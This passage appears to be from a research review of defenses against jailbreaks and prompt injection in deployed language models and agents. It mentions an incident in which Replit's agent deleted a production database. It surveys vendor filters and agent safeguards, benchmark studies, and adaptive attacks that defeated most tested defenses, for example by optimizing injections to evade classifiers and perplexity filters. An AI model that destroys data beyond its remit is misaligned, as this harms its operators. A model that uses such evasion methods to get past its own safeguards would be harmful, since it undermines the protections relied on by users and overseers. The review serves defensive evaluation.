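- The default settings rely on the model's training and on fixed filters against child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. Google Cloud recommends them where nobody expects malicious input.
- Configurable filters check the model's answers for categories such as hate and harassment. The customer sets the threshold for blocking. These filters don't check prompts.
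- System instructions tell the model which topics to avoid. Google Cloud warns that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks and prompt injection.
- "Gemini as a filter" is a second call to a fast, cheap Gemini model, which judges the input or the answer against the customer's own policy.
- Model Armor is a paid service that screens prompts and answers for jailbreaks, prompt injection, malware and other risks. Customers can also use it with models on other companies' clouds. Google Cloud gives its drawbacks as cost and latency, the delay that users experience.

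Google Cloud describes the configurable filters as robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. This is partly convincing, since a prompt that jailbreaks the model may not get past a separate filter. But the filters check only the answer, and Anthropic found that attackers could get past a classifier of that kind by having the model disguise its output. Anthropic now uses a classifier that checks the answer together with the user's message.

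Google Cloud doesn't name a research paper behind any of these options. "Gemini as a filter" works much like Llama Guard, but the idea is simple enough that Google's engineers may have come up with it independently. The documentation describes what Model Armor looks for but not how the detector works, so an outsider can't match it to a publication.

Some defenses are also optional and protect an application only if the customer turns them on. Future AGI reports that the Gemini API has five adjustable filters, including one for jailbreaks, and that all five are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Future AGI has an interest in this point because it sells a product to fill the gap. Google tells developers that the API has built-in safety filters but that application owners are responsible for using the model safely. Neither source gives the share of applications that turn the filters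 on.

The table lists deployments with a public document behind them and is not a census.

| Defense family | Deployed form | Closest published research | Who runs it | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Probes against misuse in Gemini | The same paper | Google | *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* |
| Internal monitoring and guardrail | Probe on all traffic, then a combination of probe and classifier | Anthropic's own Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic's post on the new classifiers |
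| Internal monitoring | Activation classifiers that can pause an answer | Activation probes, such as those Zou and colleagues tested | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card |
| Guardrail | Safety reasoner for suspicious conversations | Llama Guard has a similar design | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card |
| Guardrail | Smaller models that read requests and context for Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Google | Dragan and Popa, as Future AGI reports |
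| Guardrail | "Gemini as a filter" | Llama Guard has a similar design | Companies that build on Gemini | Google Cloud |
| Guardrail | Model Armor | Unclear | Paying customers of Google Cloud | Google Cloud |
| Guardrail | Content filtering in Azure OpenAI | Unclear | Microsoft, for its customers | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI documentation |
| Prompting | System instructions about forbidden topics | Self-reminders are similar | Companies that build on Gemini | Google Cloud |

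### A count of defenses for agents

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) counts adoption directly, using 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It covers agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. The systems include coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain.

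They sorted defenses by how a human takes part in a security decision. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug on a shop's checkout page. While looking for a solution, the agent opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's passwords to an outsider. Each of the five categories would work differently:

- Scope configuration sets limits on what the agent can touch. If the programmer has confined it to one folder and turned off its network access, it cannot send the passwords.
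- Runtime approval pauses the agent before it acts. The programmer sees the command and can reject it.
- Policy specification means that someone has written rules in advance, for example that the agent must never upload files.
- Trust labeling marks the web page as untrusted. The system tracks what the agent does with the page's content and doesn't let it trigger a sensitive action.
- Intent anchoring treats the programmer's original request as the standard. An automatic check notices that sending passwords has nothing to do with fixing the checkout page and stops it.

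| Category | Papers | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labeling | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang, Li and Tian conclude that researchers concentrate on the categories that industry ignores. The two zeros in their table support this conclusion better than the rest of the table does. They call intent anchoring and trust labeling the most heavily studied categories in their abstract, but policy specification has the most papers and is also common in products. Intent anchoring has no more papers than runtime approval.

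The detailed tables behind the count name 30 different papers, some of them in two categories. Of these, 19 belong to at least one category that products use, and 11 belong only to trust labeling or intent anchoring. Most of the classified papers therefore study a kind of defense that companies deploy, though companies don't necessarily deploy the methods in those papers. In policy specification, for instance, researchers tend to propose formal rules that a separate program enforces. Many products use configuration files instead, and some just give the model plain-language instructions and rely on it to follow them. A successful prompt injection can override these instructions.

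One of the 19 is RTBAS, a method that asks for approval only when an action seems risky. Wang, Li and Tian cite results in which it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, and they report that no production system has adopted it. They also write that Codex approximates this method by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and asking the user only when an action would reach outside it. Codex might count as an adopter if adoption includes reimplementing the mechanism.

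The zeros also depend partly on definitions and timing. Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer attaches labels to data inside its platform, but Wang, Li and Tian leave it out because users cannot see the labels and the count covers only mechanisms in which a human takes part. Two of the five papers on intent anchoring appeared in 2026, so they were at most four months old when the count ended. The other three had been public for longer, as had most of the work on trust labeling, so recent publication cannot explain why products did not use that earlier work.

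The count of 14 systems with policy specification may be too high, because the table behind it gives each layer of rules its own row. Claude Code has three rows and Cursor has two, so the 14 rows cover only 11 products. Counted by product, the share would fall from 67% to 52%.

Wang, Li and Tian go further and take the pattern as evidence that companies learned from experience that human participation is more reliable than any automatic alternative. The count can't establish this, because it covers what products contain and not why companies chose it. They are more cautious about why some defenses have no adopters. They reject the idea that the burden on users is the reason, since intent anchoring requires no effort from users and the least demanding forms of trust labeling have no adopters either. They suggest that companies find it hard to sell a safeguard that nobody sees, and that users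 react badly when an agent refuses a request for no visible reason, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested either hypothesis. The cost of running the defenses might also play a role. For example, MELON, an intent-anchoring method, runs the task a second time with the user's request masked and compares the results.

The popular mechanisms are practical to ship, but their wide adoption doesn't show that they stop attacks. Claude Code can produce dozens of approval prompts when asked to reorganize a program's login code, and users who face so many tend to click without reading. Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, but this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, which Wang, Li and Tian attribute to limits that were too broad.

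Most of these defenses address prompt injection and mistakes by agents. They don't work as well against jailbreaks because the user is the attacker, so asking the user to approve the model's next step doesn't help. Limiting what an agent can access still helps, since a jailbroken agent without network access can do less damage, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from writing a forbidden answer.

Wang, Li and Tian also exclude defenses that run without human involvement. This rules out SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, perplexity filters and circuit breakers, which are among the best-known published jailbreak defenses. Because the method excludes them, their absence from the results isn't evidence of whether any company uses them. Supporting the claim that most published jailbreak defenses go unused would require a separate count.

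### How to count jailbreak defenses

Counting the published defenses that have been adopted in production would require a list of publications, a list of products and a rule for matching them. The rule would affect the result most, because companies rename things. OpenAI's safety reasoner and Google's "Gemini as a filter" both use a language model to judge text by written rules, as Llama Guard does. Neither product would count as an adoption of Llama Guard if the rule required the published code or an explicit citation. Both would count under a looser rule, but they might then also count as adoptions of every other paper that proposes a language model as a judge.

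Counting defenses developed inside a company together with those from university papers creates another problem, because the two take very different routes to production. Anthropic published its classifiers and also runs them. Google's researchers wrote about probes that they were preparing for Gemini. These published defenses reached products, but the researchers worked for the company that controlled the product and did not have to persuade anyone outside it to change a system.

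An invented example shows how much the rule for counting adoption matters. Suppose a researcher collects 100 published jailbreak defenses, 10 from model developers and 90 from universities. Under a strict rule, she can link six of the developers' defenses and one of the universities' to a product. The overall adoption rate is 7%, but it is 60% for developers and about 1% for universities. Under a looser rule, she also counts 12 university defenses whose mechanism appears in a product under another name, which raises the overall rate to 19%. Most defenses count as unused under either rule, but she might conclude from the strict count that university research hardly ever reaches products, and from the looser one that companies often use its ideas without its code.

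Both counts would still miss anything companies don't disclose. Wang, Li and Tian relied on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports, and they note that products may contain other, undisclosed mechanisms. This limit would matter more for jailbreak defenses, because users can see an agent's approval prompts but not a filter or a probe.

The timing of disclosure can also distort a count. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's capabilities and safety. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised such transparency at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine on April 2 that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had not published one. On May 20, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced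 a white paper on the security of the Gemini 2.5 models, with indirect prompt injection as its main example. Someone counting in April would have recorded less than someone counting in late May, even if Google had changed nothing in the product.

Disclosure has since become more detailed. Google published a long safety report for Argon in the month of its general release. But detailed reports tend to focus on the dangers developers consider most serious, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. An inventory based on them will cover defenses against those dangers better than the ordinary filters that handle everything else.

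An outside catalog can at least record that documentation is missing without treating that as proof that a feature doesn't exist. The AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, records what companies document about their agents and links to archived copies of the pages. For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, it lists safety monitoring and training that teaches the model to recognize high-stakes actions. Its entry for interoperability standards in the Gemini apps is "None found", so Google may have built something that the search didn't find.

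## Benchmark comparisons on fixed sets of attacks

A published defense may be missing from products because it doesn't work very well. Its original paper is weak evidence that it works, since the people who built the defense usually chose the attacks too. Several research groups have therefore tested many defenses against the same attacks. None found a defense that was best at everything, and some of their results contradict one another.

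### The five studies

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, tested how well 15 defenses could distinguish stored jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. It measures detection, so it doesn't show whether a model would have answered the prompts the defenses missed. Wang and colleagues' survey of guardrails, first posted in June 2025, also compared them on security, efficiency and the effect on ordinary users.

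*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole pipelines, in which an attack has to get past a filter on the prompt, the model's own training and a filter on the answer. Xu and colleagues built Security Cube, a framework that scores attacks, defenses and the automated judges that decide whether an attack succeeded. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested defenses in combination as well as one at a time.

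| Study | Attacks | Defenses | Models | Main result | What the ranking depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | 2,220 stored malicious prompts | 15 | Not needed for most defenses | A small trained classifier detected 96% of attacks from familiar datasets and 91% from unfamiliar ones | Which datasets supply the attacks |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 | 9 guardrails in 13 variants | Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B | The best guardrail cut average attack success on Llama 3 from 23.7% to 13.5% | The weight given to security, speed, memory and false positives |
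| Xin and colleagues | 10 | 6 filters | 7, including GPT-4o | OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, missed at most 9% of any attack | Whether false positives count |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 10 for the attacks, 2 for the defenses | The best defense stopped at least 96% of the successes of 11 attacks | The attack and the model behind the defense |
| Luo and Han | 19, with 5 chosen to test defenses | 15, plus combinations | 9 | The strongest recommended combination cut attack success by 97.4% | Which defenses survive a first round on answer quality |

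Most of these attacks use the same prompts regardless of the defense. Some studies also include attacks that write new prompts as they run. Wang and colleagues used three such attacks among their nine, so their averages combine both types.

### Why no defense came out best

A defense's measured performance can vary widely with the attack. The top performer in Security Cube was Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal states, much as an activation probe does. With Mistral 7B as the protected model, it blocked all the LLM-Adaptive attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 20% of those from an attack that translates forbidden requests into other languages.

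A defense's effectiveness also depends on the model it protects. The self-reminder, which adds a few sentences to the system prompt, stopped 96% of the LLM-Adaptive attacks that succeeded without it on Llama 3, but 16% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think the reminder works less well on Mistral because that model has weaker safety training.

Rankings that combine several measures also depend on how much weight each measure gets. Wang and colleagues scored every guardrail from 0 to 1 on attack success, delay, memory, false positives and the share of attacks it let through, then gave the five scores equal weight in an average. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first with 0.83. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, came last with 0.51 in the version that checks prompts, although that version had the lowest attack success rate.

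The plain average gives the two security measures two fifths of the weight. If they had three fifths, with the rest split evenly among the other measures, the version of WildGuard that checks answers would score highest. WildGuard, a guardrail built on a language model, would get about 0.83, and Prompt Guard would get about 0.77. A hospital and a games company could reasonably choose different weights and so pick different guardrails from the same results.

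Two studies also reached nearly opposite results for Prompt Guard. Both included the TAP and DrAttack attacks, run against versions of the Vicuna model. Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard let through 96% of the TAP prompts and 99% of the DrAttack prompts, while Xin and colleagues report that it flagged every prompt from both attacks.

In the second study, however, Prompt Guard also flagged every harmless prompt, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. The two studies' results may differ because Prompt Guard labels text as harmless, an injection or a jailbreak. A tester who counts both injection and jailbreak labels as blocks will get more detections and more false alarms than one who counts only jailbreak labels. A company that read only one of these papers would not expect the other's results.

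Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. This holds without Prompt Guard, because o3 also caught nearly every attack, though it flagged 14% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. They also note that earlier papers may have overestimated how well attacks work by testing models without any filters. For example, TAP succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against Mistral alone, but Llama Guard missed only 8% of those attempts when it checked both the prompt and the answer.

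### Combining defenses

If different defenses miss different attacks, using several together should help. To test this, Luo and Han first ran 19 attacks on models without added defenses and picked five to represent the main types. They then dropped the defenses that hurt answer quality most, tested the rest against the five attacks, and combined the best ones.

On its own, a newer version of Prompt Guard cut attack success by 54%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard cut it by 70%. Together they cut it by 82%. Another pair, Llama Guard and WildGuard, cut it by 84% when they checked the answers. All four together cut it by 94.6%, but a judge model then preferred the answers to those of a reference model about 8% less often.

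Of the original successes, 5.4% remained, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the two pairs missed attacks independently. This suggests that the pairs miss some of the same attacks. Adding more guardrails of a similar type therefore brings less protection than would be expected from their separate scores.

The results also differ by family of defense. The best single guardrail cut attack success by 80%, while the self-reminder, the best of the defenses that add text to the prompt, cut it by 18%. The defenses that developers disclose are mostly guardrails and probes, the families that do best in the benchmarks. These results show little sign that companies are ignoring a clearly better method.

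### SmoothLLM outside adversarial suffixes

SmoothLLM, which puts random typos into copies of a prompt, still works well against GCG's gibberish strings. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 14%. But averaged over all nine attacks on Llama 3, the success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, the worst result of the 13 variants, and 23.7% with no guardrail.

Wang and colleagues suggest that changing characters mainly helps against attacks that rely on an added suffix, since readable prompts still work with a few typos. This would explain why SmoothLLM does little against most of the other attacks, but not why the average got worse.

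Most of the increase comes from one attack, a set of 600 conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several messages. Its success rate on Llama 3 rose from 22.7% to 89.3% with SmoothLLM. If this attack were excluded, the averages would be 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it, and SmoothLLM would no longer be last. SmoothLLM probably gives almost no general protection. The evidence that it makes models less safe is much weaker, because it comes mainly from one attack that SmoothLLM was not designed to stop.

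The other studies give companies no better reason to choose SmoothLLM. Zizzo and colleagues found that it did badly on some sets of harmless questions, a weakness the original paper's tests had not revealed. Luo and Han included it among their 15 defenses but did not test it against the five attacks, because it missed their shortlist, which was based on answer quality.

### Familiar attacks and unfamiliar ones

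A classifier can overfit, meaning that it learns to recognize the jailbreaks in a particular collection but not jailbreaks in general. To test for this, Zizzo and colleagues divided their datasets into two groups. They trained four classifiers on most of the prompts in the first group, then tested them on the rest of that group and on the second group.

| Defense | Trained on the first group? | Attacks detected, first group | Attacks detected, second group |
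|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (uses single words only) | Yes | 62% | 40% |
| BERT | Yes | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 86% | 76% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 96% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 2 | No | 73% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | No | 92% | 94% |

All four trained classifiers detected fewer attacks in the second group. Overfitting is probably part of the reason, but Llama Guard 2's detection rate also fell by 24 percentage points, and the testers had not trained it on either group. The second group may be harder for some defenses, and it has only 376 malicious prompts. A fall in detection on new data is a good warning that a score won't carry over to a product, but it doesn't by itself show why.

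Small classifiers still did surprisingly well. DeBERTa detected more attacks than Llama Guard 2 in both groups, although it is a much smaller model. Zizzo and colleagues suggest two explanations. Public datasets may already cover most kinds of jailbreak, in which case a small classifier is good enough. Or large guardrails may handle new attacks better, but the public datasets are too narrow to show it. Which guardrail a company should choose depends heavily on which explanation is right, and the benchmark results are consistent with both.

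Defenses without a trained classifier can also overfit. RPO, which adds a string of tokens found by search, is a likely example. When Luo and Han added RPO's published string to prompts from their own five attacks, it cut attack success by only 2.2%. The string probably fits the attacks and models used to find it, so companies can't count on it working against other attacks or on other models.

### Old attacks on newer models

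An attack in a fixed set loses much of its value once developers train their models to refuse it. Three well-known attacks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna, a model from 2023, but on none to GPT-4o and at most 1% to Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak. GPT-4o answered 7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5%, so the three attacks did worse than asking directly. Luo and Han think modern safety training has taught models to recognize such characters.

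It is hard to measure a defense on a model that already resists most attacks. GCG, for example, succeeded on only two of 100 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A defense that stopped both would cut attack success by 100%, but a result based on two answers could easily be luck. Luo and Han got success rates near zero in trial runs on the most advanced closed models, so they ran their main defense tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The attacks still work on those models, but few companies would now choose them for a new product.

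They repeated the final tests on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest models tested in the five studies. The three combinations they recommended cut attack success by 85% to 100%. This is encouraging, but both models are small, and developers have since released much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

A model's release date only roughly predicts which attacks it will refuse. Xu and colleagues found that the LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, but never on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which resisted most of the others. After two further experiments, the researchers concluded that exposure to the test questions during training could not account for newer models' improvement.

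### How judge errors change a score

The language models that usually judge the answers make mistakes in both directions. The effect on the attack success rate follows from a short formula:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

A judge's miss rate is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmless, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmful. Suppose a judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and researchers make 1,000 attack attempts with and without a defense.

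| | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really harmful | 500 | 20 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 450 | 18 |
| Harmless answers it marks as harmful | 25 | 49 |
| True attack success rate | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Reported attack success rate | 47.5% | 6.7% |

The judge's errors barely change the reported attack success rate without a defense, but they more than triple it with one. The defense stopped 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the paper would report 86%. A perfect defense would have a reported attack success rate of 5%, because the judge would count some failed attacks as successes. Comparisons between defenses therefore depend more on the judge as the defenses improve.

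Xu and colleagues measure a judge's error as the gap between the success rate it reports and the rate that human reviewers find. In the example without a defense, the judge got 75 answers wrong, but the gap is only 2.5 percentage points because misses and false alarms partly cancel out. They therefore also use Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that compares the labels attempt by attempt and corrects for agreement by chance.

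The example assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with every defense, but a defense that changes the style of the answers may also change how often the judge is wrong. The studies also use different judges. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success, while Luo and Han used a judge from HarmBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. According to Luo and Han, no judging method is clearly the best at matching human judgments.

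The number of attempts can matter even more than the judge. When Luo and Han sent Vicuna harmful requests without a jailbreak, it gave a harmful answer to 58% of them within five tries and to 98% within 80. They therefore gave all attacks in the same category an equal number of tries.

### Attacks in benchmarks and in the field

Benchmark attacks come mainly from research papers. Of the nine attacks that Wang and colleagues used, only one consists of prompts collected from real users, and people had shared those prompts because they were jailbreaks. According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of prompt logs that attackers left behind, most of these attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

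The logs aren't a representative sample of attackers, because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, many of whom were using AI coding tools. More careful attackers may use other methods, and logs about cybercrime show little about how someone would seek help with a biological weapon. Still, the finding suggests that benchmarks give too much weight to unusual prompts.

Comparing defenses on a fixed set of attacks could favor the wrong ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 of the shared jailbreak prompts, but it let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, which are written in ordinary language, when Llama 3 was the protected model. A classifier that recognizes the typical form of a jailbreak can score well on a benchmark but do little against an attacker who writes plainly.

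Benchmark requests also tend to be openly harmful, so that testers can agree on what the model should refuse. Real requests are often less clear. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask for help finding a flaw in a program, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish between them. According to Cisco Talos, the central problem for guardrails is supporting legitimate security work without also helping attackers. Identity checks and account monitoring can help, but a benchmark of single prompts doesn't measure their effect.

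### What fixed sets are good for

Reusing a fixed set of attacks saves time and compute. Xu and colleagues found that the LLM-Adaptive attack needed an average of about 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes per request on Llama 3. Once researchers have stored the resulting prompts, anyone can run them against another defense without repeating that work. However, the prompts are somewhat less effective on other models. In tests on three newer open models, LLM-Adaptive's stored prompts worked 43% of the time, the highest rate of any attack, and those of the weakest attack worked 4% of the time.

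Comparisons on a fixed set of attacks are also repeatable. If every defense receives the same prompts, a difference in detection can't come from one defense having faced an easier set. Other researchers can check the result, and a company can run the same test on its own system before it spends money on expert attackers. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a defense that misses many old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones, while one that catches them may still fail when attackers adapt. When Xin and colleagues let one attack adjust to OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%.

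Fixed sets are most useful after a company has installed a defense. Suppose a guardrail blocks 960 of 1,000 stored attacks in March, but only 880 in April, after engineers update it to reduce false positives. The engineers can spot this regression at once and look at the 80 or more prompts that the guardrail used to block and now lets through. A product has to keep blocking public jailbreaks because they are easy to find and copy, even if they reveal little about how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

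## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defense

Researchers who adapt their attacks to each defense have broken nearly all the defenses they chose to test, including some that companies sell or distribute. Their work has made many published scores hard to believe, but it does much less to explain why defenses go unused.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Adaptive testing became standard in research on image classifiers. The attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier mislabels it. The usual attack uses the classifier's gradients to choose the changes. Some defenses seemed to work because they made the gradients useless, without making the classifier any harder to fool.

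In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to the attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. One of the other two defenses, which trained the classifier on attacks generated during training, held up better. Its classifier still labeled 47% of the attacked pictures correctly.

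Researchers responded by running adaptive tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defenses with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses and got past every one, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers, but each needed tuning to its target, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

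One successful attack is enough to break a defense, so showing that a defense works means showing that no attack can succeed. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough, so a good score in an adaptive test is stronger evidence the harder the attacker tried.

Research on language models largely lost the habit of testing defenses against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that testing is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. Researchers tend to reuse old collections of prompts or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense.

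### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their attacks to each one. Their paper was released in October 2025 and later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They tested only two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections, so the study provides much less evidence about jailbreak defenses than its total suggests.

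The study used four kinds of attacker, with different access:

- A gradient-based program had full access to the model's internals. Only RPO faced this attacker.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and revised the attack, with five attempts in a session and 32 sessions for each test case. Its weights changed as it learned what scored well. The score drew on the probabilities that the defended model assigned to the desired text, which many products don't reveal. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper it was trying to defeat.
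- A search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, up to 800 times per test case, while another model rated its progress. Against filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was running.

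| Defense | Attack type in the test | Attacker behind the adaptive rate | Original or static success rate | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | Prompt injection | Search | 21% | 95% |
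| StruQ (trains the model to separate instructions from data) | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (a Llama model trained to resist injections) | Prompt injection | Search | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI (small classifier) | Prompt injection | Search | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt Guard (small classifier) | Prompt injection | Search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard (small classifier) | Prompt injection | Search | 0% | 71% |
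| Model Armor (Google's paid filter) | Prompt injection | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel (checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task) | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | Prompt injection | Search | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handling email, travel and workplace chat encounters planted instructions. The static rates come from one standard attack template. For Circuit Breakers, the first figure is the average from Zou and colleagues' main tests on Llama 3, which covered more attacks than their comparison with probes. A dash marks a rate that Nasr and colleagues show only in a chart.

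MetaSecAlign fits the paper's argument best, because the attack success rate against it rose from 2% with a static template to 96% with adaptive attacks. Several other defenses had already done badly against the template. On Gemini, the template worked 30% of the time with no defense, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with Prompt Guard, so neither filter had a good static score for an adaptive attack to overturn. PIGuard and MELON had good static scores there, because they stopped the template every time.

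Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of how well the defense works. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The search attacker's results on a second model, GPT-5 Mini, make the conclusion less clear. In the table, "tries" is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the attacker never succeeded.

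| Defense | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini | Tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tries, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 13 | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 14 | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 14 | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 81% | 30 | 81 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 75% | 21 | 45 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 49% | 46 | 82 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 56% | 22 | 76 | 59% |
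| MELON | 71% | 20 | 110 | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting don't make a model more robust. The results for Gemini fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Part of that gap may be luck, because the search for attacks ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they haven't tested this.

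They also write that all the filters substantially reduce the agent's usefulness. PIGuard and Protect AI did, cutting the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, but the share was still 72% with Prompt Guard on the same model. PIGuard was the hardest defense to beat on Gemini, but a company that installed it would have had an agent that failed most ordinary tasks.

### People against programs

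People broke every challenge in the contest. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. However, a public product also faces many attackers, so the group's result is more relevant to a company whose attackers can share what they find.

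A defense can also make attacks much harder even when the success rate against it is 100%. In one contest scenario, 11.1% of the attacks submitted against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without a defense, and 0.4% worked with MELON, so someone still got through. In other cases the share rose, as it did with Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 28.8% to 43.7%. These figures can't rank the defenses, because people chose how much effort to spend on each challenge and each defense had only one scenario.

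The study also left out defenses, such as CaMeL, that have the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They point out that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. The study defeated the 12 defenses it chose to test, but at least one other approach to prompt injection would have done better. Planning first offers little protection against jailbreaks, where the user writes the request that the agent plans from.

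### What adaptation adds to an attack

An adaptive attacker usually also gets more attempts and more computing power than a static one. A study has to hold both constant to measure how much adaptation itself contributes.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, made this comparison for two of eight defenses. The eight were three detectors, four changes to the agent's input, and extra training of the model. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and succeeded against every defense in more than half of 100 test cases.

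One of the eight defenses was the perplexity filter. Zhan and colleagues used an attack program that could control the model while keeping perplexity low, which earlier programs had struggled to do. On an agent built on Vicuna 7B, strings optimized to get past the filter succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 24% for strings that ignored it. On an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 61% and 22%. Against a defense that paraphrases outside text, adapting the attack raised its success rate on the Llama agent from 8% to 54%.

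The detectors did just as badly. On the Vicuna agent, a trained classifier caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% after the attacker adapted to it.

Both models were small and already old, and Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone. The attacks were also less reliable when the harm required several steps. Averaged over the defenses, attacks that needed one harmful action succeeded 90% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 87% on the Llama agent. The rates fell to 68% and 57% for attacks that had to find private data and then send it, because the attacker had optimized only for the first step.

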